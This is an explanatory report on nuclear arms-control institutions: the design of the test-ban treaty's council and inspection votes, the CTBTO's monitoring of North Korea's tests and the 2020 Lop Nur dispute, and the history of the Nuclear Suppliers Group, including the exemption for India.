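China's later conduct suggests a reason for its objection to using the IAEA. Under the IAEA Board's ordinary rules, a simple majority could have ordered an inspection, and China spent the final months of the talks opposing a simple-majority rule in the new organization's council. That reason does not explain the position of the United States, which wanted inspections to be easy to start. The United States also appears to have changed its mind, which suggests that it had no fundamental objection to the IAEA.

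### A council of 51

The Executive Council mattered because, between the annual meetings of all parties, it would decide on inspections and consider suspected violations. The five nuclear-weapon states wanted permanent seats on it, and so did India, Israel and Pakistan. Many other states refused to repeat the privileges that the NPT and the Security Council gave the five. At one point, Japan proposed having no council.

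Under one plan, every member of the IAEA's Board that joined the test-ban treaty would automatically sit on the treaty's council, and the parties would elect the rest. This would keep non-parties off the council and guarantee seats to countries with large nuclear industries, such as Germany and Japan. According to ACRONYM, some non-nuclear countries objected that the plan discriminated against developing states, rewarded nuclear activity and put "the foxes in charge of the henhouse". They thought that having no reactors or weapons should count in favour of letting a state judge others.

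Rebecca Johnson, who led ACRONYM's work on the talks, writes in a history published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that the council has 51 seats instead of the 45 first proposed because African and European delegations pressed for more. The seats are divided by region: Africa has 10; North America and Western Europe, 10; Latin America, 9; South-East Asia, the Pacific and the Far East, 8; Eastern Europe, 7; and the Middle East and South Asia, 7.

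One of each region's seats rotates among its states in alphabetical order. At least a third of the region's seats go to states that rank highly on criteria such as nuclear capability, monitoring stations on their territory and contributions to the budget. The region fills the rest by election or rotation.

The formula gave the nuclear powers a good chance of continuous membership without calling their seats "permanent". It also kept a weaker version of the IAEA's preference for states with advanced nuclear technology. The alphabetical seat prevented any region from shutting out an unpopular member forever. Israel had feared being excluded this way, and several Arab governments objected to having Israel in their region at all. Making these changes to the IAEA's existing Board would have required amending the agency's Statute.

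### Thirty votes for an inspection

Diplomats called the two basic ways of starting an inspection "red light" and "green light". Under a red-light rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, while under a green-light rule it goes ahead only if enough members vote in favour. Australia's 1994 draft used a red light, which helps the state requesting the inspection, whereas a green light protects the state under suspicion.

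The United States wanted quick access in a first phase. China preferred compulsory consultation of up to three days, followed by a two-thirds vote. Israel, usually close to Washington, sided with China on this because it feared its neighbours would demand repeated visits to its Dimona nuclear site. It proposed ten days of consultation, a two-thirds vote and a right to exclude sensitive places. India and Pakistan also wanted access to be hard to obtain.

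In May 1996, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, proposed that a simple majority could approve an inspection. The American delegation said it could accept this. China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, said his country could not and threatened not to sign the treaty. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) explains that Beijing had counted likely votes and wanted to be sure that the United States and its allies could not start an inspection whatever the evidence. China asked for a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, but said it would accept three-fifths as a compromise. The Americans agreed to three-fifths, and the treaty requires at least 30 affirmative votes.

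Requiring 30 votes rather than 26 to start an inspection could matter to a government because of how the seats are divided. Eastern Europe, Latin America, and North America with Western Europe hold 26 seats between them. If all their members agreed, they could start an inspection alone under a simple majority, but with a threshold of 30 they would need votes from Africa or Asia. This is only an illustration, since the three groups include Russia and Cuba and would rarely vote together. Abstentions and absences also make an inspection less likely, because only votes in favour count towards the 30.

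Other provisions partly offset the higher hurdle. Inspectors must arrive within a week of a request. They may stay for 60 days, and for up to 70 more if the council agrees, but they need separate council approval to drill. The inspected state may shield sensitive facilities unrelated to the treaty. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay for the inspection and face other penalties.

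According to Johnson, this vote was the only substantive change to Ramaker's text of 28 June. India was furious that Ramaker had reopened the text for China while India's own demands on disarmament went unanswered. India later used its veto in Geneva, so the treaty reached the General Assembly by another route.

### Whose evidence counts?

Negotiators also argued over what information a state could use to justify a request. "National technical means" is the diplomatic term for information a state gathers with its own instruments, such as satellites and seismic stations, but delegations disagreed about what it covered. The United States wanted to admit any kind of information, and cited the 1991 discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme as proof that nobody should rely entirely on an international system. China and Pakistan, which both said they had been victims of false American intelligence,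 wanted to admit none. Sha accused unnamed states of appointing themselves the world's police.

Several governments looked for a middle way:

- Russia would accept data of the kind that the international stations collected, but not intercepted communications or reports from human sources, which it called espionage.
- France proposed to admit national data but give it less weight.
- South Africa wanted the CTBTO to evaluate such data objectively.
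- Iran, at first a firm opponent, suggested in February 1996 that national data could supplement a request but not form its basis.

Ramaker's final wording allows any relevant information, including from national technical means, if a state obtained it in accordance with "generally recognised principles of international law". Delegations understood that condition to rule out spying. He also stated for the record that verification would rest on objective information and respect sovereignty.

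The disputes over evidence and votes were connected. Britain, France and Russia were willing to support China's three-fifths threshold if China accepted the use of national information in requests. The treaty included both. A state may present its own intelligence, which countries with few satellites cannot easily check, but it has to persuade 30 members to act on it.

Delegations also disagreed over who should interpret the international data. The United States wanted the data centre to process and distribute measurements and governments to interpret them. Many developing countries lacked the experts to do this and could not have taken a useful part in the council's decisions without some analysis from Vienna. By late 1995 opinion was converging on a compromise in which the organization's staff would make the data intelligible and flag suspicious events but leave the final judgment to governments.

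Enforcement raised the same worry about the great powers. Under Sweden's 1993 draft, cases would have gone from the IAEA's Board to the Security Council, as safeguards violations do. Johnson writes that the final treaty dropped the Council's formal enforcement role because many states feared that its permanent members would use their vetoes to protect themselves or their allies. Grave cases can still go to the United Nations, and the Council keeps its ordinary powers, so verification and enforcement remain divided between separate bodies even though the treaty's procedure doesn't give the Council a formal role.

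### What an IAEA department could not have solved

The technical considerations of expertise, cost and speed either slightly favoured the IAEA or were neutral. An autonomous IAEA department could have hired the seismologists, taken over the experts' network and saved some overheads. Speed depended more on the treaty's voting rules than on which organization hosted verification.

The disputes over seats, votes and admissible evidence were about how accusations would be judged, and they ruled out using the IAEA's existing Board. No government that expected to accuse another or be accused wanted to leave the decision to 35 states chosen for other purposes. But an IAEA department with its own council could have had the same 51 seats and 30-vote rule as the new organization. The department would still have answered to the IAEA's Director General in some matters, and two sets of member states would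 have had to share one secretariat. This may be part of what Australia meant by legal and political problems.

Habit probably mattered as well. The same delegations had recently finished negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had its own council and secretariat, and Australia borrowed heavily from it. They could copy its model for a separate organization, whereas they would have had to design a self-governing department inside the IAEA from scratch. The Arms Control Association describes the resulting organization as "structurally independent from" the IAEA but working in collaboration with it, which is close to what Australia proposed in March 1994.

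## What can the test-ban monitor do while its treaty is not in force?

The CTBTO can monitor for nuclear explosions almost anywhere on Earth, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the CTBT takes effect. Governments have supplied the money and stations for monitoring since the 1990s, but inspectors need a legal right of entry. Negotiators gave test-ban verification its own treaty, so that right depends on the treaty's ratification.

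### The 44-state rule

The CTBT takes effect 180 days after the last of 44 named states has ratified it. According to the Arms Control Association's *CTB Treaty Executive Summary*, all 44 belonged to the Conference on Disarmament and had nuclear power or research reactors by the IAEA's count. The list includes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan, so no nuclear-armed state would have to give up testing while a rival carried on. The requirement also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect. The NPT needed ratification by only three named governments and any 40 others, and it took effect in 1970 without France or China.

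Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported that 179 states had ratified the CTBT by September 2026. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify before it enters into force had not. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, list six that have signed but not ratified (China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States) and three that have not signed (India, North Korea and Pakistan). States that have ratified can hold conferences to urge the others to do so, but they cannot waive the requirement.

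Russia joined the nine in late 2023, when it revoked its 2000 ratification. It said it wanted parity with the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia remains a signatory and says it will not test unless the United States does. The American position has hardened too. In October 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the UN's annual resolution supporting the treaty. The resolution passed by 168 to 1, with 3 abstentions. This was the first US vote against it, according to *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026). The US delegation explained that the country was not currently pursuing ratification.

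Until the treaty enters into force, its 187 signatories, including China, Russia and the United States, have a weaker duty to respect its central purpose, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. No institution can inspect a signatory to check whether it is doing so.

### Who runs and pays for the network

All signatories pay towards the Preparatory Commission, whether or not they have ratified the treaty. Their shares are based on the UN's own budget scale, so the United States and China are charged the most, although both are among the nine states whose ratification the treaty still needs to enter into force.

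Host states own and operate the stations. Under the treaty, as set out in FAS's *Article IV*, the organization pays to build, upgrade and run most of them. For the auxiliary seismic stations, which send data only on request, it pays mainly to transmit and authenticate the data and to make any necessary upgrades.

This arrangement relies heavily on goodwill. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea, several monitoring stations in Russia stopped transmitting, and a Russian official pointed out that sharing their data was voluntary. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reported in August 2026 that funding problems also threatened the monitoring work.

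### From a tremor to a bulletin

According to CTBTO (2026), the International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 were certified as of February 2026. The system is designed to use four technologies.

| Technology | Planned stations | What they pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the oceans |
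| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-frequency sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80, plus 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, radioactive gases |

Seismic stations are the first to detect an underground test. Waves from the explosion reach nearby stations before distant ones, and computers at the data centre in Vienna search for the place and time of origin that fit all the arrival times. They then request data from auxiliary stations to narrow the estimate. The centre issues automatic lists of events within hours, and analysts later correct them.

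The centre next screens out events that look natural. A source tens of kilometres down must be an earthquake, because nobody can bury a bomb that deep. Shallow events are harder to classify. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction and produces strong compressional waves, whereas an earthquake slides rock along a fault and produces relatively stronger shear waves. The centre publishes a screened bulletin of the remaining events, but member states can get all the raw data and repeat the analysis.

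Radioactive traces can show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical, which seismic waves cannot. The most useful traces are radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything, so it can seep out through cracks in the rock. Analysts use weather records to work out where the air at a station came from. They have to be careful, because nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon.

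The system can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026), who heads the organization's staff, puts that at two to three per cent of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. Stations often record much smaller events, but the recordings don't show what caused them. At known test sites, where analysts can compare a new signal with records of old explosions, the limit for identification may be a few tonnes or less, according to a 2020 study quoted by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

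### North Korea's six tests

The system has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, the only ones any state has announced since 1998. The magnitudes below are the organization's own.

| Test | Magnitude | Xenon found by the network |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | Yes, in Canada about two weeks later |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | Yes, in Japan 55 days later |
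| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | None firmly linked to the test |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | None firmly linked to the test |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | None firmly linked to the test |

North Korea's first nuclear test had a yield of less than a kilotonne, and the monitoring network was only partly built, but 22 of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion. A station at Yellowknife in northern Canada later detected xenon-133 that analysts traced to North Korea. Sixty-one seismic stations recorded the 2009 test, and 94 recorded the 2013 test. More than a hundred stations contributed data on the 2017 test, which shook the ground roughly a hundred times as hard as the first.

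In 2013, the station at Takasaki, Japan, detected a small amount of xenon in two forms, one of which decays about twice as fast as the other. Their ratio changes over time, so it shows roughly when they formed. It pointed to a nuclear explosion more than 50 days earlier, which matched the February test.

The network found no xenon in 2009, so it never obtained physical proof that the explosion was nuclear. Few people doubted that it was, because North Korea had announced the test and an equally large chemical explosion would have been very hard to stage in secret. All six North Korean tests were fairly easy cases because they took place at one known site and the government wanted the world to know about them.

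### What happened on 22 June 2020?

A harder case arose in 2026. At the end of October 2025, President Donald Trump had announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with others. Within days his energy secretary explained that this did not mean nuclear explosions. The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Preparations for Possible Nuclear Tests in Response to Trump* (2025) reported that President Vladimir Putin nevertheless told his ministries to draft proposals on possible preparations for tests. His spokesman said Russia would keep its moratorium unless the United States broke its own.

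On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, gave the Conference on Disarmament a different explanation, saying that Trump had meant Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' moratoria (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). American reports had already accused Russia of very small explosive tests. DiNanno added that China had secretly tested on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Russia also denies testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

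Floyd first stated that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. On 17 February he added that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events" 12 seconds apart, far below the 500-tonne level, and that the data were not enough to establish their cause. The two statements are compatible, because the network can record a tremor without identifying it as a test, but many readers of the first could reasonably have concluded that nothing had happened.

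American officials reached a firmer conclusion using data from the organization's own network. They said that a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded by a station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan, fitted a single explosion at China's Lop Nur test site, not mining or an earthquake. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, examined the event independently and found the strong compressional waves typical of an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can look similar when the evidence comes mainly from one good station. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

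The location is also uncertain. Floyd's published coordinates put the two events about 60 kilometres apart, and Rusten places both more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the former test site. NORSAR said it could not determine the position precisely.

DiNanno attributed the weak signal to decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy passes into the rock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that decoupling could shrink the apparent yield by a factor of 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in hard rock, the kind found at Lop Nur. A 300-tonne test there could therefore look like one of about 8 to 15 tonnes. So the American account is physically possible, but a small earthquake would also produce a small signal, and the published evidence does not show which occurred.

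The uncertainty matters because small tests can be useful. According to the same study, explosions below 100 tonnes could help with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and those between 100 tonnes and a kilotonne could help improve a weapon's design.

### What an inspection could have added

Under the treaty, a state can demand that another state explain a suspicious event within 48 hours and, if the answer does not satisfy it, request an inspection. An inspection needs 30 council votes, a threshold negotiators settled on in 1996. The organization's staff have rehearsed inspections, including in a five-week exercise in Jordan in 2014, but they have no right to carry out a real one until the treaty is in force.

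Even with the treaty in force, an inspection might not have settled this dispute. The United States made its allegation more than five years after the event, when the aftershocks and short-lived gases had long gone. The treaty also limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, equivalent to a square about 32 kilometres on a side, so inspectors would probably have had to choose between the two locations. The treaty might have helped more in June 2020, if the United States had been willing to share its suspicions immediately.

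Even if the treaty entered into force, governments would still make the final judgment about compliance because, as FAS notes, the treaty gives the staff no power to state conclusions about it. This causes little trouble after a large explosion, when the data leave little room for argument, but when the signal is tiny, governments can interpret the same data to suit themselves.

Some remedies do not require the treaty to be in force. Rusten proposes that the nuclear-weapon states voluntarily install neutron detectors at their test sites, which could show whether an experiment had started a self-sustaining chain reaction. *US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its own ability to detect decoupled tests. The following week, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*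 (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that Washington was pressing Beijing for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

### Did a separate body help?

The case for the separate organization is that it built a worldwide monitoring system while its treaty was stalled. Governments that would not ratify still paid for and hosted stations. China, for example, began certifying two more seismic stations in October 2025 (Global Times, 2025). Rusten considers the network far more effective than its designers expected. Its data also support tsunami warnings and research, which gives governments another reason to keep it running.

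Floyd goes further and credits verification with the global norm against testing. He points out that there were more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen announced in the thirty years since. The timing weakens his explanation, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, before the treaty or its network existed. The monitoring system probably did more to sustain the halt than to start it, because a government considering a militarily important test now has to expect others to detect it.

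It is also unclear how much of this success came from keeping the monitor separate from the IAEA. The signatories could build stations early because they created the Preparatory Commission by a resolution, which needed no ratification. They could have funded a department of the IAEA in the same way. Like the Commission, that department would have had no right to inspect a suspected test, because states agreed to such inspections only in the treaty, which is not in force. The main obstacle is the 44-state rule, which would have blocked inspections whichever organization employed the inspectors.

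## Why are nuclear export rules set by a suppliers' group outside the treaty?

The NPT obliges exporters to require safeguards on nuclear sales, but it does not specify which equipment this covers or create a body to decide. India's 1974 nuclear test showed how a buyer could misuse peaceful imports. France, a major exporter, had not then joined the treaty and would not accept rules tied to it, so the main exporters met outside the treaty. They kept their group outside it even after France joined in 1992.

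### What Article III.2 asks of exporters

Article III.2 bars parties from supplying two kinds of goods for peaceful purposes to any state without nuclear weapons, unless safeguards apply to the nuclear material involved. The first is nuclear material, such as natural or enriched uranium and plutonium. The second is equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the materials that can fuel a reactor or a bomb.

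The treaty never defines "especially designed or prepared". A complete reactor qualifies, but a pump or a valve is harder to classify. The article also omits technology, such as reactor designs, and dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Argentina, speaking for the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), pointed out both omissions at the 2022 review conference, in a speech reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026).

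The wording is also unclear about buyers outside the treaty. NPT members without nuclear weapons already accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The wording could require a country that never joined to accept safeguards at all its nuclear sites in return for an import, or only at the site that uses the imported goods.

In 1971 a group of exporters and potential exporters, eventually fifteen, began meeting in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on what the article required. They wanted a shared definition of the equipment and common terms of sale, so that no exporter could win business by offering looser terms. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they reached consensus in 1972, and the IAEA published their terms in September 1974. The list became known as the trigger list, because the sale of a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards.

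The committee set three conditions for sales to a state outside the NPT that the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. The buyer must not use the material for explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on the imported goods and the material they produce, and must not resell them to another such state without the same safeguards. The committee took the narrower view of the treaty by not requiring safeguards at the buyer's other nuclear sites.

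The Zangger Committee still exists and has 39 members, all NPT parties. Its decisions are not legally binding, and its mandate is limited to Article III.2.

| | Article III.2 | Zangger Committee | NSG since 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies it | All NPT parties, by law | 39 governments, voluntarily | 48 governments, voluntarily |
| Specially designed equipment | Covered but undefined | Listed | Listed |
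| Technology, such as designs | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Dual-use goods | Not covered | Not covered | Listed |
| Safeguards in a buyer outside the NPT | Unclear | On the imported goods and the material they produce | On all its nuclear activities |

### India's test and the London meetings

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on British government archives, explains that no safeguards applied to the reactor, partly because the two countries had agreed the deal before the IAEA existed. India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their exports only for peaceful purposes, and the test showed that such a promise gave little assurance without inspectors.

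The Zangger conditions would have required safeguards on a reactor like CIRUS. The main problem was that important exporters might not apply them. France had refused to join the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. An American official, Charles Van Doren, told the British that the Zangger Committee's approach was unacceptable to France because of the committee's link with the treaty.

Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff came up with the idea of a new meeting of suppliers that July. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany, and kept the group small to improve the chances of agreement. The seven met in London in 1975. The NSG's history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), dates the Zangger Committee to 1971 and the NSG to 1975. The NSG had fifteen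 members by 1978, when it first published its guidelines.

France would discuss common rules but not a formal institution, and it wanted the rules to apply equally to buyers inside and outside the NPT. The seven suppliers agreed quickly on most points. Buyers would have to guard the material against theft, ask permission before reselling sensitive items and promise not to make nuclear explosives. Suppliers would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

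The seven governments could not agree on full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities. Before the third meeting, British officials thought that four supported the idea and that two more would accept it if France did. France refused throughout the 1970s.

After September 1977, the full group did not meet for more than thirteen years. France argued that another meeting would revive developing countries' suspicion that the suppliers were ganging up on them. Meanwhile, President Jimmy Carter's administration had turned to a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which it hoped would discourage reprocessing.

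Pakistan was buying dual-use equipment for a uranium enrichment plant during these years. As early as 1976, Britain suspected that Pakistan wanted inverters, which are electrical devices with many industrial uses. Some inverters can also drive centrifuges. Britain had no forum for proposing a common control, so it restricted its own exports and approached other manufacturing countries one by one.

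Stewart thinks an active suppliers' group would probably have coordinated such controls. That is plausible, but meetings alone might not have been enough, because France preferred informal contacts and British officials were wary of involving the Soviet Union in a dispute with Pakistan.

The NSG met again in The Hague in March 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme had strengthened support for tighter controls. By then France was ready to accept full-scope safeguards. At a meeting in Warsaw in spring 1992, the group adopted full-scope safeguards as a condition of sale and agreed on a list of dual-use goods. France joined the NPT that August.

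By the end of 1992, every member of the NSG also belonged to the NPT, so the original reason for meeting outside the treaty no longer applied. There were still practical reasons to keep the group. The Zangger Committee could not control dual-use goods, because Article III.2 does not mention them, and the NSG could change its rules without amending a treaty. NSG members also preferred to set the rules without most of their customers. In 1975 they had discussed inviting buyers, possibly including India and Pakistan, and Russia raised a similar idea before the 1991 meeting, but the group did not act on either suggestion.

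### How the group works

Part 1 of the NSG's guidelines covers goods and technology specifically for nuclear use, and includes the group's own trigger list. Before approving a sale, the exporting government should have formal assurances from the buyer's government about peaceful use, security and resale. Under a rule added in 1994, it should also refuse any sale it thinks might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer meets every other condition.

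Part 2 covers dual-use goods. The same item could be used in a factory or a centrifuge plant, so a government has to judge what the buyer will do with it. Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build equipment that was on the trigger list. In 2004 the members also agreed to create a basis in national law for blocking exports of unlisted items that might be meant for a weapons programme.

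Governments coordinate these national decisions by sharing their refusals. When one government refuses a licence for a dual-use item, it tells the others, and they should consult it before approving a similar sale. Otherwise a buyer turned down in Germany could place the same order in Japan. The second government may still approve the sale after consulting the first.

Changes to the guidelines can take years to reach national law. One American rule, described in the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Commerce Control List Nuclear Suppliers Group Update*, covered changes the group agreed to in June 2019 and June 2022.

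Consensus makes the rules more likely to be followed, because every exporter in the group has accepted them. But the rules can be no stricter than the most reluctant member will accept. The group did not require full-scope safeguards until France agreed to them, although the United States had required them for its own exports since 1978.

### Inspections as a condition of sale

Before 1992, a country outside the NPT could import a reactor under safeguards and run an uninspected one nearby. The Warsaw decision required a buyer without nuclear-weapon status under the NPT to have a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering all its current and future nuclear activities. Members could still honour existing contracts and make exceptions for safety.

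Suppliers could thus rely on IAEA inspections instead of sending their own inspectors to every customer. The IAEA also gained, because it cannot make a country accept comprehensive safeguards, but suppliers can refuse to sell to any country without them.

At the 1990 NPT review conference, a committee recommended making full-scope safeguards a condition of supply, although the conference as a whole failed to agree on a final declaration. The NSG adopted the condition in 1992, and the NPT parties endorsed it for new supply arrangements in 1995. A third body, the IAEA, carried out the inspections that the condition depended on.

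The arrangement makes exporters depend on IAEA inspections, which they do not control. In 2005 the NSG agreed on a procedure for members to suspend sales to a country that had broken its safeguards agreement. It also asked suppliers and buyers to arrange substitute safeguards in case the IAEA could no longer work in the buyer's country. Each government still decides for itself whether to stop selling, so an IAEA finding does not automatically end trade.

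### The exemption for India

The 1992 rule shut India out of most nuclear trade. The NPT counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so India is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state despite its arsenal. It could not meet the rule's condition because it would not open its weapons facilities to inspectors.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to work towards civil nuclear trade. For this they needed the NSG, which then had 45 members, to exempt India from its export rules. The United States proposed waiving the requirement that India place all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. Members could then sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for peaceful use in safeguarded civil facilities, while India's military facilities stayed closed to inspectors.

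In return, India offered to separate its civil and military plants, sign an Additional Protocol and keep its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests. It also promised to follow the NSG's guidelines, support limits on the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and work towards a treaty ending production of material for bombs.

More than a dozen members objected at first, according to the Southeast Missourian's *US-India nuclear agreement approved by 45-nation group*. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* reports that Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the demands for changes. They wanted to ban sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India and to end trade if it tested again. India insisted on an exemption without such conditions.

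India was not a member of the group, but in practice it helped to write its own exemption. The decisive talks took place in Vienna from 4 to 6 September 2008. A senior Indian official told Varadarajan (2008) that small committees drafted compromises and American diplomats passed each one to the Indians, who accepted, changed or rejected it.

On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated the promise not to test. The final text bases the exemption on India's commitments, and several objectors took this to mean that a test would end the trade. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" in that case. The United States also persuaded governments to drop the ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales, partly because the group was already negotiating general limits that would probably exclude India.

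Diplomatic pressure mattered too. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's secretary of state, telephoned foreign officials during the meeting, and one diplomat told Reuters that many delegations felt pushed into the decision. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand seem to have held out longest.

China's role is less certain. The Indian official said that China's delegates raised no specific objection but asked for time to consult their government. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, reports that China encouraged the last objectors, that Bush then reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao, and that the Chinese delegation stayed away on the final day. An absent member cannot block a consensus, so by staying away China avoided both supporting the exemption and stopping it.

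The objectors did not get an automatic end to trade if India tests a nuclear weapon. Members can call a meeting after a test, but a joint decision to cut off trade would again require consensus, so one member could block it. This matters less because any exporter can still stop its own sales. US law requires American trade to end after an Indian test unless the president intervenes.

Srivastava argues that the deal was a net gain for non-proliferation. It put 14 of India's 22 operating power reactors under permanent safeguards, and he expected the share of Indian facilities under safeguards to reach about 90 per cent eventually. He reasoned that India would not give up its weapons and that the NPT could not admit it as a nuclear-weapon state, so the realistic alternative to the deal was less inspection.

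Critics replied that inspecting India's power reactors does little to limit its arsenal while its weapons plants remain closed to inspectors. The Arms Control Association called the promised Additional Protocol largely symbolic for the same reason. Imported fuel could also help the weapons programme by freeing India's own uranium for it.

The exemption also departed from the principle that the NPT parties had endorsed in 1995. All the NSG's members belonged to the NPT by 2008, yet they exempted a country that had never joined. The other NPT parties had no vote, and the next review conference could not have reversed the decision.

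### Pakistan, China and a stalled application

Congress approved the American agreement with India within a month, and France and Russia were already preparing their own. Pakistan wanted similar treatment but never received an exemption.

China still supplied reactors to Pakistan after joining the NSG in May 2004, the date given in the membership list in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019). By then it had built one power reactor at Chashma and agreed to build a second, which the rules allowed as an existing commitment. It later supplied two more reactors there and two larger ones near Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024. China argued that the later sales also fell under its earlier cooperation with Pakistan. The United States disputed this for the third and fourth Chashma reactors and said they needed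 an exemption.

China's reactor sales to Pakistan began with a contract in the early 1990s, before the Indian exemption, but the exemption made them harder to oppose because the governments that objected had just approved their own sales to India. Pakistan does not meet the 1992 condition because its weapons facilities are not under IAEA safeguards, although the reactors China sold it are. The group could not stop China because each member interprets the guidelines for itself.

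India could buy from the suppliers after 2008, but it also wanted to join their group. The United States backed its membership from 2010, and India formally applied in May 2016. Pakistan applied a few days later. The group has admitted neither country, because neither belongs to the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

The NSG's own documents list membership of the NPT or a similar treaty among the factors that governments should consider, rather than as a requirement, so members could admit India if they all agreed. China has been the most prominent opponent and has argued for a common approach to all applicants outside the NPT. Once admitted, India could veto Pakistan's entry.

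### The complaint under Article IV

Many developing countries complain that the suppliers agreed among themselves on rules that restrict the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV of the NPT. The article promises the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and technology, but only about a quarter of the treaty's parties take part in the NSG, which sets the export rules.

NPT meetings have repeatedly taken up this complaint, and the Zangger Committee's 2026 paper, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, collects the resulting texts. In 1990 a committee of the review conference asked that export conditions not hamper NPT parties in acquiring listed goods for peaceful nuclear energy. In 1995 a working group called for wider participation in the talks that shape the rules. In 2000 the parties agreed that supplier arrangements should be transparent, but none of these texts gave buyers a vote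 in the NSG.

The suppliers reply that export controls make nuclear trade possible, because a government will sell more readily if it trusts that the buyer will not make a bomb. In their 2026 account, circulated by the IAEA, they add that few NPT parties have been refused listed goods, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. They also note that most members are major importers and give the same assurances when they buy. They argue that every government has to make its own export decisions because Article III.2 puts the duty on "each State Party".

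This is a good answer to the charge of a general embargo, but outsiders cannot easily check it because the group's discussions are confidential. A count of refusals also misses buyers who never apply because they expect to be turned down. The reply is weakest for enrichment and reprocessing. Under the guidelines, suppliers should hold back this technology even from NPT members that have kept all their obligations, and Article IV contains no such exception. The suppliers can point out that the article requires peaceful uses to conform with the ban on acquiring weapons, but the treaty's parties have never agreed on how far that requirement justifies restrictions.

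The reply also doesn't address who makes the rules. The NSG publishes its guidelines, holds seminars and invites other states to adopt them, but a state that adopts them gains no say in later changes. The exemption for India added to the resentment, because India had stayed outside the NPT and built bombs, yet gained access to nuclear trade without accepting the full inspections required of others.

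### The planned US–Saudi agreement

The guidelines set a minimum, and an exporter can ask for more in its own agreements. The United States does this through "123 agreements", named after the section of its Atomic Energy Act that requires them for major nuclear exports. In November 2026 the planned agreement with Saudi Arabia was still awaiting approval in Congress, according to *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory'* (nuclear-news, 2026). The agreement neither requires an Additional Protocol nor forbids Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. Non-proliferation experts have criticised it for leaving both routes to a bomb open.

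The IAEA's head nevertheless called the agreement's provisions for inspections "very satisfactory", but the experts mainly object to the activities the agreement would allow. Inspectors can check whether a declared enrichment plant is producing fuel for reactors, but they cannot stop a government from gaining the ability to make weapons material there later.

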